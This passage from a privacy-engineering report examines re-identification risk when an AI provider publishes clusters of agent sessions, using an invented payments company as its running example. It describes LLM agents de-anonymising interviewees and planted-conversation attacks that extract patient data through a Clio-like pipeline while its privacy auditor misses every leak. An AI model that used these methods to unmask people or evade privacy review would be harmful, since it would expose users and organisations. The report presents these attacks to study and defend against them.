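People who know a system well remove far more than these tools do. To hide the deployment it describes, *Silent Success* (2026) leaves out the names of tables, modules, functions, scripts and containers, as well as file paths and commit hashes (the codes that identify versions of the software). The paper acknowledges that readers therefore can't inspect the original system.

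## Judging what code style and workflows give away

Even if a provider removed every internal name from Larkmoor's sessions, the company's code style and its developers' workflows would still be clues to its identity. Researchers have studied code style for longer, but workflows matter more for published clusters, because a cluster description can mention a procedure but contains no code.

### How code stylometry works

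Code stylometry means working out who wrote a piece of code from measurable habits. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, measured these habits with three kinds of features. Layout features include the choice between tabs and spaces and whether opening braces start a new line. Lexical features include the words in the code, such as variable names, and how often the programmer writes comments. Syntactic features come from a syntax tree, a diagram of the code in which an "if" statement, for example, branches into its condition and the steps that follow. The tree shows habits such as deep nesting, and it stays the same when someone reformats the file.

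Caliskan-Islam and colleagues turned each file into a list of numbers and trained a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each tree votes for an author, and the share of votes serves as a confidence score.

The files came from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems. This matters because in an ordinary project, a classifier might only learn who works on the website and who works on the database. With nine files from each of 250 programmers, the classifier identified the right author about 95% of the time, and with 1,600 programmers its accuracy was about 93%. In a smaller test with 62 programmers, accuracy was 96% using syntactic features alone and 89% using layout and lexical features.

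These were closed-set tests, in which the true author is always one of the candidates and the classifier only has to pick the closest match. In an open-set test, the author may not be a candidate, so the classifier must also detect when no candidate matches. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran a small open-set test by training on 30 programmers and rejecting any answer with less than 15% of the votes. This rejected all 420 files by 30 other programmers, though one file received 14.7%. Someone who finds anonymous company code faces an open set with a great many candidates.

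General-purpose language models can now identify who wrote a piece of code without special training. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, gave models one sample of code from each candidate and ran a tournament over several rounds. The models picked the right author from 500 C++ programmers 65% of the time, and from 686 Java programmers 68.7% of the time. A random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time. The experiments date from 2024, so newer models would probably do better. However, every repository in these two collections had a single contributor, which is rare in a company.

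*Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (Ravich and Fire, 2026) tests a model that judges whether two changes to a shared project, the Linux kernel, have the same author. On developers it had not seen in training, the model scored 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored almost the same using only the commit messages, in which developers describe their changes. Anyone releasing raw agent sessions should therefore worry about the developers' own prompts and commit messages at least as much as their code.

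Short code samples are harder to attribute. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, found that their best model was right 50% of the time on snippets of up to 50 tokens (words, symbols or parts of words). Accuracy rose to 73% for 101–200 tokens and 82% for 501–1,000.

### Whose style an agent's code has

In an agent session, the agent writes much of the code. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 proposed code changes from five agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It identified which agent had made a change with an F1 score of 97.2% (F1 counts both missed and false matches). *AgenTag* (2026) extends this to agents absent from the training data. The agent's style points to a tool that thousands of companies use, so it does little to identify any one of them.

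It is less clear how much of a developer's style survives when an agent writes the code. Ravich and Fire didn't separate AI-assisted changes from the rest, and they list this as an open question. Code that people write themselves may also be getting less varied. *code_transformed* (2025) reports that naming in public code has become more like that of language models.

*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) reports that the average difference in naming style between new Python repositories fell by 19.7% from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. Tamura and Tsugawa can't tell whether language models caused the drop. In five of the six programming languages they studied, people who had worked on the same repository still named things more alike than people with no such connection. Colleagues at a company would probably share some habits too, but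 a slight average resemblance is far from enough to identify anyone.

### Whether a company has a style

A company's style comes mostly from what its developers share: templates for new projects, instruction files for agents, and linters (programs that check code against a set of rules). Dipongkor et al. point out that linters and style guides make developers at the same company harder to tell apart. Shared rules make the company easier to recognise only if they are unusual. If Larkmoor formats its code with Go's standard formatter, its layout will look like that of most other Go projects.

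Instruction files vary much more. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular public repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. Only 1.0% of projects with such a file had instructions that nearly duplicated another owner's, and only 3.4% shared even one paragraph word for word with at least two other owners. Projects share individual rules more often. For example, 36.7% of files with rules about commit messages require the same public format.

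A complete instruction file could therefore identify an organisation, but only to someone who has another copy to compare it with. The file's effect on the code is a weaker clue, because agents don't reliably follow a project's conventions, according to *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026).

No published study appears to have tested whether code style can identify one company among many. The results for individual developers don't answer this question, because a company's code mixes the habits of many people and agents. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues left code with mixed authorship and code written under an imposed style guide to future work.

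A two-sentence cluster description reveals almost no code style, because the model quotes no code and writes in its own words, whichever company's sessions are in the cluster. A provider that publishes only these descriptions can give stylometry a low priority.

Stylometry matters if the provider releases raw sessions, shares them with outside researchers or quotes code as an example. Cleaning the code helps to some extent. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested whether language models could tell which model had written a piece of code. After they removed comments, type labels and local names, ten of the twelve results they re-tested fell to chance. A classifier trained for the purpose could still separate most of the pairs, so this kind of cleaning shouldn't be the only protection.

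### How ordinary details combine

Workflows are harder to hide than code style because a cluster description is about the task. The Larkmoor cluster's name mentions a ledger, staged releases and a settlement freeze. None of these is rare, but perhaps few companies have all three.

Suppose there are 20,000 companies that could be behind a cluster, and that the release also gives the main programming language. All the percentages below are invented:

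| Attribute | Share of all companies | Companies left if attributes are independent | Share of companies still in the running | Companies actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a payment ledger | 10% | 2,000 | 10% | 2,000 |
| Releases software in stages | 20% | 400 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Stops releases before a daily deadline | 10% | 40 | 60% | 600 |
| Writes the service in Go | 15% | 6 | 25% | 150 |

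The third column multiplies the number of companies by each share in turn:

20,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 6

Multiplying the shares leaves six candidates, but this works only if the attributes are independent, as with adding up the bits from separate names. Payment companies are probably much more likely than others to release in stages and to stop before a deadline. The fourth column therefore gives each share among only the companies that have all the attributes above it. Multiplying these shares leaves 150 candidates, 25 times as many.

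Assuming that traits are independent can also overestimate how many companies share them. If 2% of the companies run old mainframe computers and 5% make mobile games, multiplication predicts that 20 do both. But the two rarely go together, so there may be only one, and a cluster that mentions both would identify it.

Procedures that a regulator requires can narrow the search even faster. Suppose a regulator requires a particular end-of-day report from only nine licensed payment systems. A description that mentions the report narrows the candidates to those nine, and the regulator may well publish their names.

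The order of the steps can be distinctive too. Many companies test a release, get it approved and send it out, but far fewer would have their treasury department sign it off between the first group of servers and the second. *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining* (Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a made-up hospital log in which one patient stands out because their second step was "antibiotics".

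A few details combined can single out many real records. In a log of 43,809 applications for EU farm payments, the amount paid was enough to single out 40.9% of the applications. Adding the number of land parcels raised this to 69.8%, and five attributes together raised it to 84.5%. The applicants were individual farmers, so the figures don't carry over to software companies, but adding attributes should have a similar effect.

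Some of those applications were unique only because the log was a sample. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues estimated that 16.1% would be unique in the full population by amount paid alone. (Their 97% estimate for all five attributes is hard to make sense of, because an application that is unique in the full population must also be unique in the sample.) Sampling can make a combination look unique, as it can a name, but a provider should still count real combinations by organisation where it can, because multiplying separate percentages can overstate or understate how rare a combination is.

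A combination of attributes is less useful to a reader than the arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. First, a description can draw on several companies' sessions, so there may be no single company with every attribute it mentions. This wouldn't protect Larkmoor, which supplied 95% of its cluster. Second, the reader has to find out which companies have each attribute. Public registers may list payment firms, and job adverts often mention Go, but few companies announce when they stop releasing software. Looking this up used to take an investigator hours or days.

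### Language models as investigators

Language models that can search the web have made this work much cheaper. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a model summarise each person's posts, then removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers and gave the result to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

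Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on real interviews that Anthropic had published without the participants' names. The agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves because they had no list of the participants' names to check against.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) dealt with this by creating 822 artificial interviews about real people. They chose people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, collected facts from web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write interviews that included some of the facts. Reviewers then removed direct identifiers. Human judges couldn't tell the artificial interviews from real ones.

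Wen and Li tested 15 set-ups of current models, most of them with up to ten web searches per interview. The five best named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. Three models that anyone can download did so in 15–28% of the interviews without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

Removing names did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had already identified the person and ran them through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that masks names, places and similar details. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period. They work like the four attributes in the Larkmoor example.

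The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. In six of the set-ups, 18–45% of all the names they offered were correct, compared with 89–97% of the names they marked as high-confidence. If this held for companies, a reader could run an agent on every cluster in a release and look only at the high-confidence answers. At the price Lermen and colleagues paid, 1,000 clusters would cost at most $4,000.

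Most people are harder to identify than these figures suggest. The Hacker News users had linked their real names, and Wen and Li built their interviews from pages that a search engine could find. When Wen and Li tried all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

The experiments also provide little evidence about finding an unnamed employer. Lermen and colleagues left in the names of institutions that people mentioned. Wen and Li removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could keep it if the speaker was only an employee. In both experiments, the organisation could be a clue to the person's identity, whereas a reader of business clusters would be trying to identify the organisation.

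### Whether models can recognise companies

The closest evidence on companies comes from finance. Researchers testing whether a model can predict share prices from old news often hide the company's name, so that the model can't draw on training data about what happened next. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) checks whether models can still identify the company. In each of 400 tests, a model read news with the names masked and chose among four companies of similar size from the same sector. Commercial models picked the right company 62–74% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing based on how often each company appears in the news. One freely available model was right only 32% of the time, so the ability varies a lot between models.

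*Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) finds that masking names in companies' calls with investors doesn't stop a model from recognising the firm.

More thorough editing can work. Mullins of UC San Diego describes a method in which one model repeatedly masks and paraphrases a news article until another can no longer recognise the company. In a sample of more than 500,000 articles, ChatGPT and other models then did no better than chance. But the version used in *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) requires hiding even the company's industry. Editing a cluster description this way would remove the fact that the releases involved payments.

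Recognising Larkmoor from its cluster would be harder than these tests. A reader wouldn't have a list of four candidates, and would have only a two-sentence description, while the people in Wen and Li's interviews spoke about 800 words each. The finance tests also used public news, which may be in a model's training data, but Larkmoor's checksum failures have never been in the news.

Web search helps to identify an organisation only if relevant information about it is public. In Wen and Li's experiment, once the right person appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91% of the time, but even the best set-up found the right person in only 53% of the interviews. An agent could find a conference talk by a Larkmoor engineer about the company's settlement freeze in minutes, but may never come across the company if nobody has written publicly about the freeze. The provider's check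 for public mentions of rare names should therefore cover distinctive procedures too.

Misidentifying an organisation can also do harm. If an agent confidently attributed the stuck releases to the wrong payment company, that company might have to answer for failures it never had, and the provider couldn't easily correct the mistake without revealing whose sessions were summarised.

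## Tracing what survives summarising, clustering and automated review

Larkmoor's stuck release illustrates what summarising and clustering can remove from a session and what they tend to leave:

| In the log | In the summary | In the cluster's name |
|---|---|---|
| /home/dev/lm-ledger-core | a payment ledger service | ledger |
| quayctl promote lm-ledger-core --ring 2 | the second stage of a rollout | staged releases |
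| QY-417: ledger checksum mismatch | a checksum mismatch | ledger checksum failures |
| No promotion after 16:30 (settlement freeze) | a daily settlement freeze | before settlement freeze |

The invented names disappear at the first step. The procedure survives to the end in a shortened form because the session was about it. Published measurements mostly concern names and personal details, so they are a better guide to the loss of names than to the loss of procedural detail.

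### What Anthropic measured in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues had the privacy auditor score a sample of 5,000 consumer conversations at three points in the pipeline. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2, which counts as private. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

The auditor's scale works like this:

| Score | What the text contains | Example, adapted from Clio's |
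|---|---|---|
| 1 | Details that identify one person or a small number of people | A named person has launched a named line of cheese |
| 2 | Details that could identify a specific company, website, school or community | A bubble tea shop, mentioned by name, wants a website |
| 3 | Details that narrow the search to a few thousand people | Someone invites their family to Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Mostly general information that might identify someone in the right context | A second-year computer science student wants study advice |
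| 5 | Only general information | Fellowship programmes for doctors |

These results cover only consumer chat and come from an old version of the system, whose models Anthropic planned to keep replacing. Tamkin and colleagues assumed an average conversation of 1,000 tokens in their cost estimate, but an agent session can be far longer.

The test probably involved few clusters. If each held 100 conversations, as in the same cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would make about 50 clusters. Finding no failures among 50 is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, or 60 clusters in a release of 1,000. (A table of Clio's runs lists this one as 25,000 conversations, which would lower the limit to about 1%.)

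The cluster descriptions are more private than the summaries partly because private details are scattered across clusters. In a cluster of 260 sessions, a rate of 1.5% would mean about four summaries containing them. The model that describes the cluster reads a random 50 summaries, so it would probably see one of the four or none. One company's details aren't scattered like this, because its summaries are similar and tend to end up in the same cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different steps could be correlated, and that a cluster could expose a community without exposing any one member.

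### What gets through the summaries

The summarising model sometimes includes proper nouns despite instructions to leave them all out. Tamkin and colleagues print six example summaries of chats from WildChat, a public collection. One names the game Minecraft and its add-on Custom NPCs, and another names the game Jailbreak.

Both chats then went into clusters with more general names, such as "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". The specific names disappeared because the other chats in those clusters were about other games. If every summary in a cluster had mentioned the same add-on, the model describing the cluster would probably have included it.

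Internal names are a harder case than games. To apply the rule to "quayctl", a model has to classify a lower-case command as either a proper noun or an ordinary technical term, and its classification may vary between sessions. If the name survived in only a tenth of the summaries from Larkmoor's cluster, about five of the 50 summaries given to the describing model would still contain it.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) measured how often patient details survive summarising, using 100 artificial medical chats, each about a patient with a known age, gender, symptoms and disease. They gave the chats to Claude 3 Haiku, the summarising model from 2024, with Clio's published prompt. The summaries contained the patient's gender in 53% of cases, the disease in 49%, symptoms in 27% and the age in 22%.

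The disease often survived, which isn't surprising, because the summary was meant to describe what the user wanted. A summary of a chat about kidney infections is of little use if it leaves out the kidney infection. The same is true of an agent's task. A provider can tell the model to leave out a company's name, but telling it to leave out the company's work would make the study pointless.

### Why the description brings detail back

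The model that describes each cluster must distinguish it from neighbouring clusters and choose a name that reflects most of its summaries. The second requirement protects companies in mixed clusters, but both requirements expose a company whose sessions fill a whole cluster.

Suppose 60% of Larkmoor's summaries mention a settlement freeze and nobody else's do. The effect on the 50 summaries that the model reads depends on Larkmoor's share of the cluster:

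| Larkmoor's share of the cluster | Larkmoor summaries among the 50 | Summaries that mention the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2–3 | 1–2 |
| 50% | 25 | 15 |
| 95% | 47–48 | 28–29 |

At 5%, a model that follows the prompt should ignore the freeze. At 95%, the freeze is the kind of detail the model is instructed to include, because it appears in most of the summaries and in none of the neighbouring ones.

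Larkmoor's sessions could also spread over several neighbouring clusters, especially if the provider chooses a large number of clusters. Because the neighbouring summaries would then also be Larkmoor's, the model would have to distinguish one Larkmoor procedure from another. It would be less likely to mention the freeze, which they share, and more likely to mention differences, such as a missing approval from the treasury department. A reader who recognised one of these clusters might be able to connect the others to it.

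Tamkin and colleagues write that the describing model is also told to leave out private information, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. Anyone who builds a similar pipeline from the published prompt should add one, though it may not stop the model from including a procedure that doesn't look private.

A tool's name can become more prominent at higher levels of the tree, because the merging prompt allows categories named after tools. If "quayctl" had appeared in a dozen base descriptions, it could have become a category title. A provider that publishes only the upper levels should still search them for internal names.

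In Anthropic's pilot, outside auditors linked a cluster to an open-source project even though it had passed both automated and manual review. According to Anthropic, cluster descriptions can contain phrases unique to a tool, or describe one of its functions closely enough to identify it. The prompts were substantially the same as in 2024. Anthropic now plans to change how it generates descriptions so that they repeat fewer distinctive phrases, and to try the auditors' linking method on future releases.

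Which details survive depends partly on chance. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the 2024 settings also allowed the describing model's wording to vary. A detail absent from a trial run may appear in the final one, so a provider has to check the exact text it intends to publish.

Systems that use fixed categories avoid part of the problem. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT use sorts chats into predefined labels, up to 333 for each classifier, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. No model writes new text about a group, so no generated description can reveal an internal procedure. Microsoft's analysis of health chats works more like Clio, because a model names the clusters.

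### What the auditor cannot see

In Anthropic's own test, Tamkin and colleagues gave the privacy auditor 1,237 descriptions. Of these, 607 were safe descriptions from real clusters, and 630 were similar descriptions to which models and staff had added fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details. The auditor put 98% of them on the correct side of the line between scores of 2 and 3. If all of the roughly 25 errors were missed leaks, the auditor would have missed about 4% of the unsafe descriptions.

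This is good evidence that the auditor notices private information that someone has inserted into a safe description, but weaker evidence about a description like Larkmoor's, to which nobody has added anything. Two clusters could have the same name and description even if one contains sessions from 180 companies and nearly all the sessions in the other come from Larkmoor. The second is much riskier, but the auditor has to treat them alike because it reads only the name and description. A better model or a human reviewer would have the same problem with the same input.

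The auditor's prompt defines a score of 2 broadly enough to cover any detail that could identify a company. But all three of its examples of that score include the name of a business, a programme or a place, and none shows a company that is recognisable from how it works.

The scale is also ambiguous for large organisations. A reader who recognises Larkmoor has narrowed the search to 3,000 developers, which sounds like a 3 and is acceptable, but has also identified a specific company, which should be a 2. Tamkin and colleagues use a business with 15 people as their example of an organisation when they explain what they mean by private information. For a business that small, identifying the company comes close to identifying its staff, so the two criteria rarely conflict.

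### What attackers recovered from planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could deliberately extract private information by planting their own conversations among those a system like Clio analyses. They built a copy of Clio and tried four families of models. In each trial they added one of the artificial medical chats to 1,000 real chats from WildChat, with a minimum cluster size of 50. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had to work out from the cluster descriptions which of 47 diseases the patient had.

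| Models running the system | Patients whose disease the attacker named |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% |
| Gemma | 44% |
| Llama | 42% |
| Claude | 39% |
| None (a model guesses without seeing any clusters) | 22% |

Annamalai and colleagues conclude that the attack works on up to 65% of chats, compared with 22% for guessing, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 65% is for Qwen and counts only the cases in which the attacker was confident enough to answer, while the 22% comes from a guesser who answered every time. For Claude, the figure counted the same way as Qwen's 65% is 17%. The 39% in the table, which an earlier version of the paper used as its headline, includes lucky guesses. Subtracting the 22% from it also gives 17 percentage points, so the clusters helped with about one chat in six.

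That result is still serious because the confident answers were almost always right, so an attacker can rely on those and ignore the rest.

The attack became much weaker in larger samples. In a separate test with Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could succeed 50% of the time by guessing alone. Using the clusters, the attack succeeded 63% of the time with 1,000 chats, 54% with 10,000 and 52% with 100,000. In the largest sample, only two of the successes came from the clusters. Anthropic's pilot studies used about 250,000 conversations each, so the risk to any one person was probably small. A company doesn't gain the same protection, because a larger sample also contains more of its sessions.

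The auditor didn't help when Annamalai and colleagues tested it on 163 clusters from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. They had two models score the cluster descriptions using Clio's auditing prompt, one from the same family as the rest of the system and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither gave any of the 163 a score of 2 or below, and more than half got a 5. Their explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or addresses, that age and gender are common information, and that the symptoms were generic.

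This is compatible with the 98% accuracy in Anthropic's test, because the leaks were of a different kind. Each detail was ordinary, and only a reader who already knew some of the details could identify someone from the combination. A former Larkmoor employee who reads about ledgers, staged releases and a settlement freeze could recognise Larkmoor in the same way. URANIA, a similar system with a formal privacy guarantee, resisted the attack better but produced less useful results.

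In one of the tests, which is closer to agent sessions, Annamalai and colleagues wrote 100 chats from a template in which a user asks for an app for a named company and supplies an API key to put it online. The attacker knew the company and the type of app, and tried to recover the key, an unguessable random string of 24 characters. When Claude models ran the system, the attacker recovered it from 56 of the chats. The summaries of the other 44 had left the key out.

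However, every one of these chats included a request for the company name and the key to appear exactly as written. Few developers would ask for that, and the request probably made the summarising model more likely to copy them. The 56% therefore does not estimate how often keys would leak from ordinary sessions. The test also started from a known company, so it does not measure how often a reader could identify an unknown one. It does show that a secret string can pass through every step if something in the chat makes the models more likely to keep it. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) plants known strings in artificial conversations to check for this kind of leak.

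Annamalai and colleagues used the published describing prompt, which has no privacy instruction. If Anthropic's real prompt includes such an instruction, its system may leak less than their copy of it.

### Whether planting conversations is practical

Anthropic accepts that planting conversations is possible but considers the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so attackers wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled, form a large enough cluster, and pass both automated and human review.

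Annamalai and colleagues respond that people already feed conversations to Claude on a very large scale, citing Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts that it described as fraudulent. Clio had earlier uncovered networks of automated accounts. As for human review, Annamalai and colleagues tested a version of the attack that usually kept the patient's age and gender out of the description, and it worked about as well as the original.

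In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines criticises Anthropic for overlooking this type of attack in 2024, since researchers had known for decades that planted records can defeat a minimum group size. But he notes that the experiments took place in a laboratory, and that sampling and restricted access might make the real system safe enough. Anthropic has since published the pilot's clusters, so restricted access no longer protects that data.

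The response about scale addresses only part of Anthropic's argument. Suppose users hold 50 million conversations during a study's sampling period, and the provider samples 250,000 of them, or one in 200. An operation with thousands of accounts could plant 10,000 conversations with modest effort and expect about 50 to be in the sample. But the conversation the attacker wanted to learn about would have only a 1 in 200 chance of being sampled, and planting more conversations wouldn't improve that chance. For consumer data, Anthropic is probably right that few attackers would bother.

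Business data would change this calculation. If Larkmoor's developers ran 20,000 sessions in the same period, about 100 of them would be in the sample. Someone trying to learn about the company could use sessions from any of its developers, so sampling would barely protect Larkmoor. That person might not have to plant anything either, because Larkmoor's own sessions could fill a cluster.

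## Choosing whom to protect: the user, the organisation or the deployment

In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of the places where its users ran and cycled. The map combined about a billion activities without naming anyone, and its lines were brighter where more people had exercised. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan. Few local people there used the app, so soldiers jogging around their bases accounted for much of the activity on the map.

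Requiring a minimum number of runners per path would have hidden people who ran alone, but not the busiest routes, which revealed the layout of large bases. Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster has the same weakness when most of those accounts belong to Larkmoor.

A provider therefore has to choose a privacy unit before setting any minimum. The privacy unit is the entity whose whole contribution to the data should be hidden. For agent sessions, the main candidates are the user, the organisation and the deployment.

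### The case for and against each unit

Protecting the user is the simplest option because every session already has an account and data protection law is about people. This approach works when users are unrelated, but Larkmoor can still be exposed even if each of its developers is hidden. An account is also only a rough substitute for a person, since one person can open several.

Protecting the organisation matches what business customers worry about, and it treats Larkmoor's 171 accounts as one contributor. But the provider then has to work out which organisation each session belongs to, which can be difficult. Organisations also vary in size far more than people vary in usage. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in government statistics on employers. If an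 agency hides only the effect of one employee, its figures may still reveal a business's workforce and wages too precisely. But hiding the effect of the whole Disneyland Resort, which has about 36,000 employees, would make the statistics for the surrounding region meaningless.

A deployment is one configured agent product or system, with its own instructions, tools and access keys. Much of the distinctive wording in a cluster can come from these, so protecting the deployment helps companies that build products on a provider's models. Otherwise, a product's unannounced features might show up in sessions from thousands of its clients. The provider can often recognise a deployment by its key or standing instructions. But one company can run many deployments. If ten Larkmoor departments each set up their own agent, a rule that counts deployments would count the company ten times, even though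 all ten agents work around the same settlement freeze.

### Counting five situations three ways

The best unit depends on who is behind the sessions. The numbers below are invented:

| Situation | Accounts | Organisations | Deployments | Misleading count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor gives 3,000 developers their own logins to one agent | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | Accounts |
| A coding product serves 2,000 companies through one key | 1 | 2,000, plus the product's maker | 1 | All three, in different ways |
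| Unrelated people run an open-source agent tool with their own keys | 5,000 | 800, plus people working for themselves | 5,000 by key, 1 by instructions | Deployments, if counted by instructions |
| A contractor works for six clients | 1 | 6 | 1 | Organisations |
| One person runs 200 automated accounts | 200 | 1 | 1 | Accounts |

Larkmoor alone has enough accounts to meet any plausible minimum. To count it as one organisation, the provider needs to link each login to the contract that covers it. This is usually easy because the customer's administrator sets up the logins.

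A minimum based on accounts or deployments would withhold every cluster made up of the coding product's sessions, even one about a task that all 2,000 client companies share. This is safe but wastes a lot of useful data. If the provider counted client companies instead, it could release that cluster, but the description might reveal how the product works, which is its maker's secret. The provider therefore has to count both clients and products.

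With a single key, the provider can't tell the clients apart unless the product's maker sends a code for each one. A fixed random code for each client would be enough, so the maker wouldn't have to reveal its clients' names. But if Larkmoor used the product and also had its own contract with the provider, the provider would count it twice, because nothing would connect the code to the contract.

An open-source tool has the same built-in instructions for everyone who uses it, so a provider that recognises deployments by their instructions would count only one deployment and might withhold a harmless cluster. The popular project that auditors identified in Anthropic's pilot was such a case. The provider should instead count the separate keys and, where it can, the organisations behind them.

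A cluster of sessions from a contractor with at least five clients would pass a minimum of five organisations, even though it describes one person's work. The provider also needs to know which client each session was for, which billing records don't show. The repository owner is probably the best clue, followed by ticket prefixes.

One person running many automated accounts could form a cluster that appears to have 200 members. Tamkin and colleagues describe a real network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude.ai to generate spam for search engines, until Anthropic banned it. A provider can compare payment details, sign-up patterns and the timing of requests to count such a network only once. Its abuse team probably does this already, so the research team should get that team's list of linked accounts before counting.

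Counting organisations works in three of the five situations. It leaves the product's maker exposed in one and the contractor in another, so a provider with mixed traffic needs more than one count.

### Corporate groups and personal accounts

Even when the provider knows who pays for each account, it has to decide what counts as one organisation. US employment statistics distinguish an establishment, which is a single physical location, from a firm, which can have many. A firm may also belong to a corporate group. Suppose Larkmoor buys a lending company that keeps its own contract with the provider. If both companies use quayctl, a cluster about the tool would appear to come from two organisations, but a reader who recognised the tool would connect the cluster with one group.

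The provider can find most corporate groups in company registers and commercial ownership databases, though these may be slow to record acquisitions. It makes sense to treat companies under common ownership as one by default, unless they share no systems, as with fifty unrelated companies owned by the same investment fund. The provider loses some clusters if it merges too many companies, but this default reduces the risk of exposing a customer by merging too few.

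Personal accounts are harder to assign. A Larkmoor developer who opens lm-ledger-core with a personal Pro account looks like an unrelated consumer. The provider could search consumer sessions for names that otherwise occur only in Larkmoor's sessions, but it should first check that its contracts allow it to use a customer's internal names this way. The search would also produce a sensitive list of people and their employers, so the provider should keep only the counts.

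If the provider can't determine which organisation some of a cluster's commercial sessions came from, it could treat them all as coming from one organisation. This is cautious, but it prevents gaps in the records from making a cluster look more diverse than it is.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The choice of unit matters just as much for methods with a mathematical guarantee. The best known of these, differential privacy, adds randomness to a process so that its output depends only slightly on any one record, and whoever applies it has to decide what counts as a record.

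Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. Two datasets x and x′ are adjacent if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. A process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

E could be the set of releases that contain a cluster about a settlement freeze. The formula limits how much more likely such a release can become when someone adds one record. ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and smaller values give more privacy. δ (delta) adds a small allowance to that limit, and providers usually set it close to zero. Because adjacency works in both directions, the same limit applies when someone removes a record.

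With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, or about 2.7. If a release had a 10% chance of mentioning the freeze without a particular session, including that session could raise the chance to at most 27%.

Webb and colleagues explain this kind of guarantee as a limit on a statistical test. Suppose a reader tries to work out from the release whether the data includes a certain record, and accepts being wrong 5% of the time when the record is absent. With ε = 1, the reader can detect the record at most 13.6% of the time when it is present.

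In URANIA, Liu and colleagues treat each conversation as one record, so the full guarantee covers a single conversation. The protection is weaker for a user with many conversations, and much weaker for a company.

### Why a guarantee per session doesn't protect a company

To see what happens to a company with k sessions, start with the full dataset, x₀, and remove its sessions one at a time. This gives a chain of datasets x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₖ, which contains none of the company's sessions. Each neighbouring pair in the chain is adjacent, so the formula applies at every step. If Pᵢ is the probability of some outcome with dataset xᵢ, and δ is zero for now, then

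P₀ ≤ e^ε × P₁ ≤ e^2ε × P₂ ≤ … ≤ e^kε × Pₖ

A guarantee of ε for each session becomes kε for a company with k sessions, a property known as group privacy. With ε = 1, a company with 300 sessions has a guarantee of 300, so its presence could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e³⁰⁰. Since no probability can exceed 1, this limit rules out almost nothing.

The allowance δ grows too, because each step multiplies what has built up so far by e^ε and then adds another δ. After two steps the total is δ(1 + e^ε), and after k steps it is

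δ × (1 + e^ε + e^2ε + … + e^(k−1)ε) = δ × (e^kε − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The table starts from ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 for each session:

| Company's sessions | ε for the company | δ for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.000086 |
| 15 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 300 | About 10¹²⁴ |

Once δ reaches 1, the formula allows anything, whatever the value of ε. Here that happens at 15 sessions.

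These figures are upper limits, so a real release may reveal much less. But when the release is a simple count, a per-session guarantee does not hide a large company. Suppose the provider publishes the size of the Larkmoor cluster after adding random noise suited to ε = 1, which changes the count by no more than 5 about 99% of the time. This noise hides the removal of one session, which lowers the true count from 260 to 259, but not the removal of all Larkmoor's sessions, which lowers it to 12.

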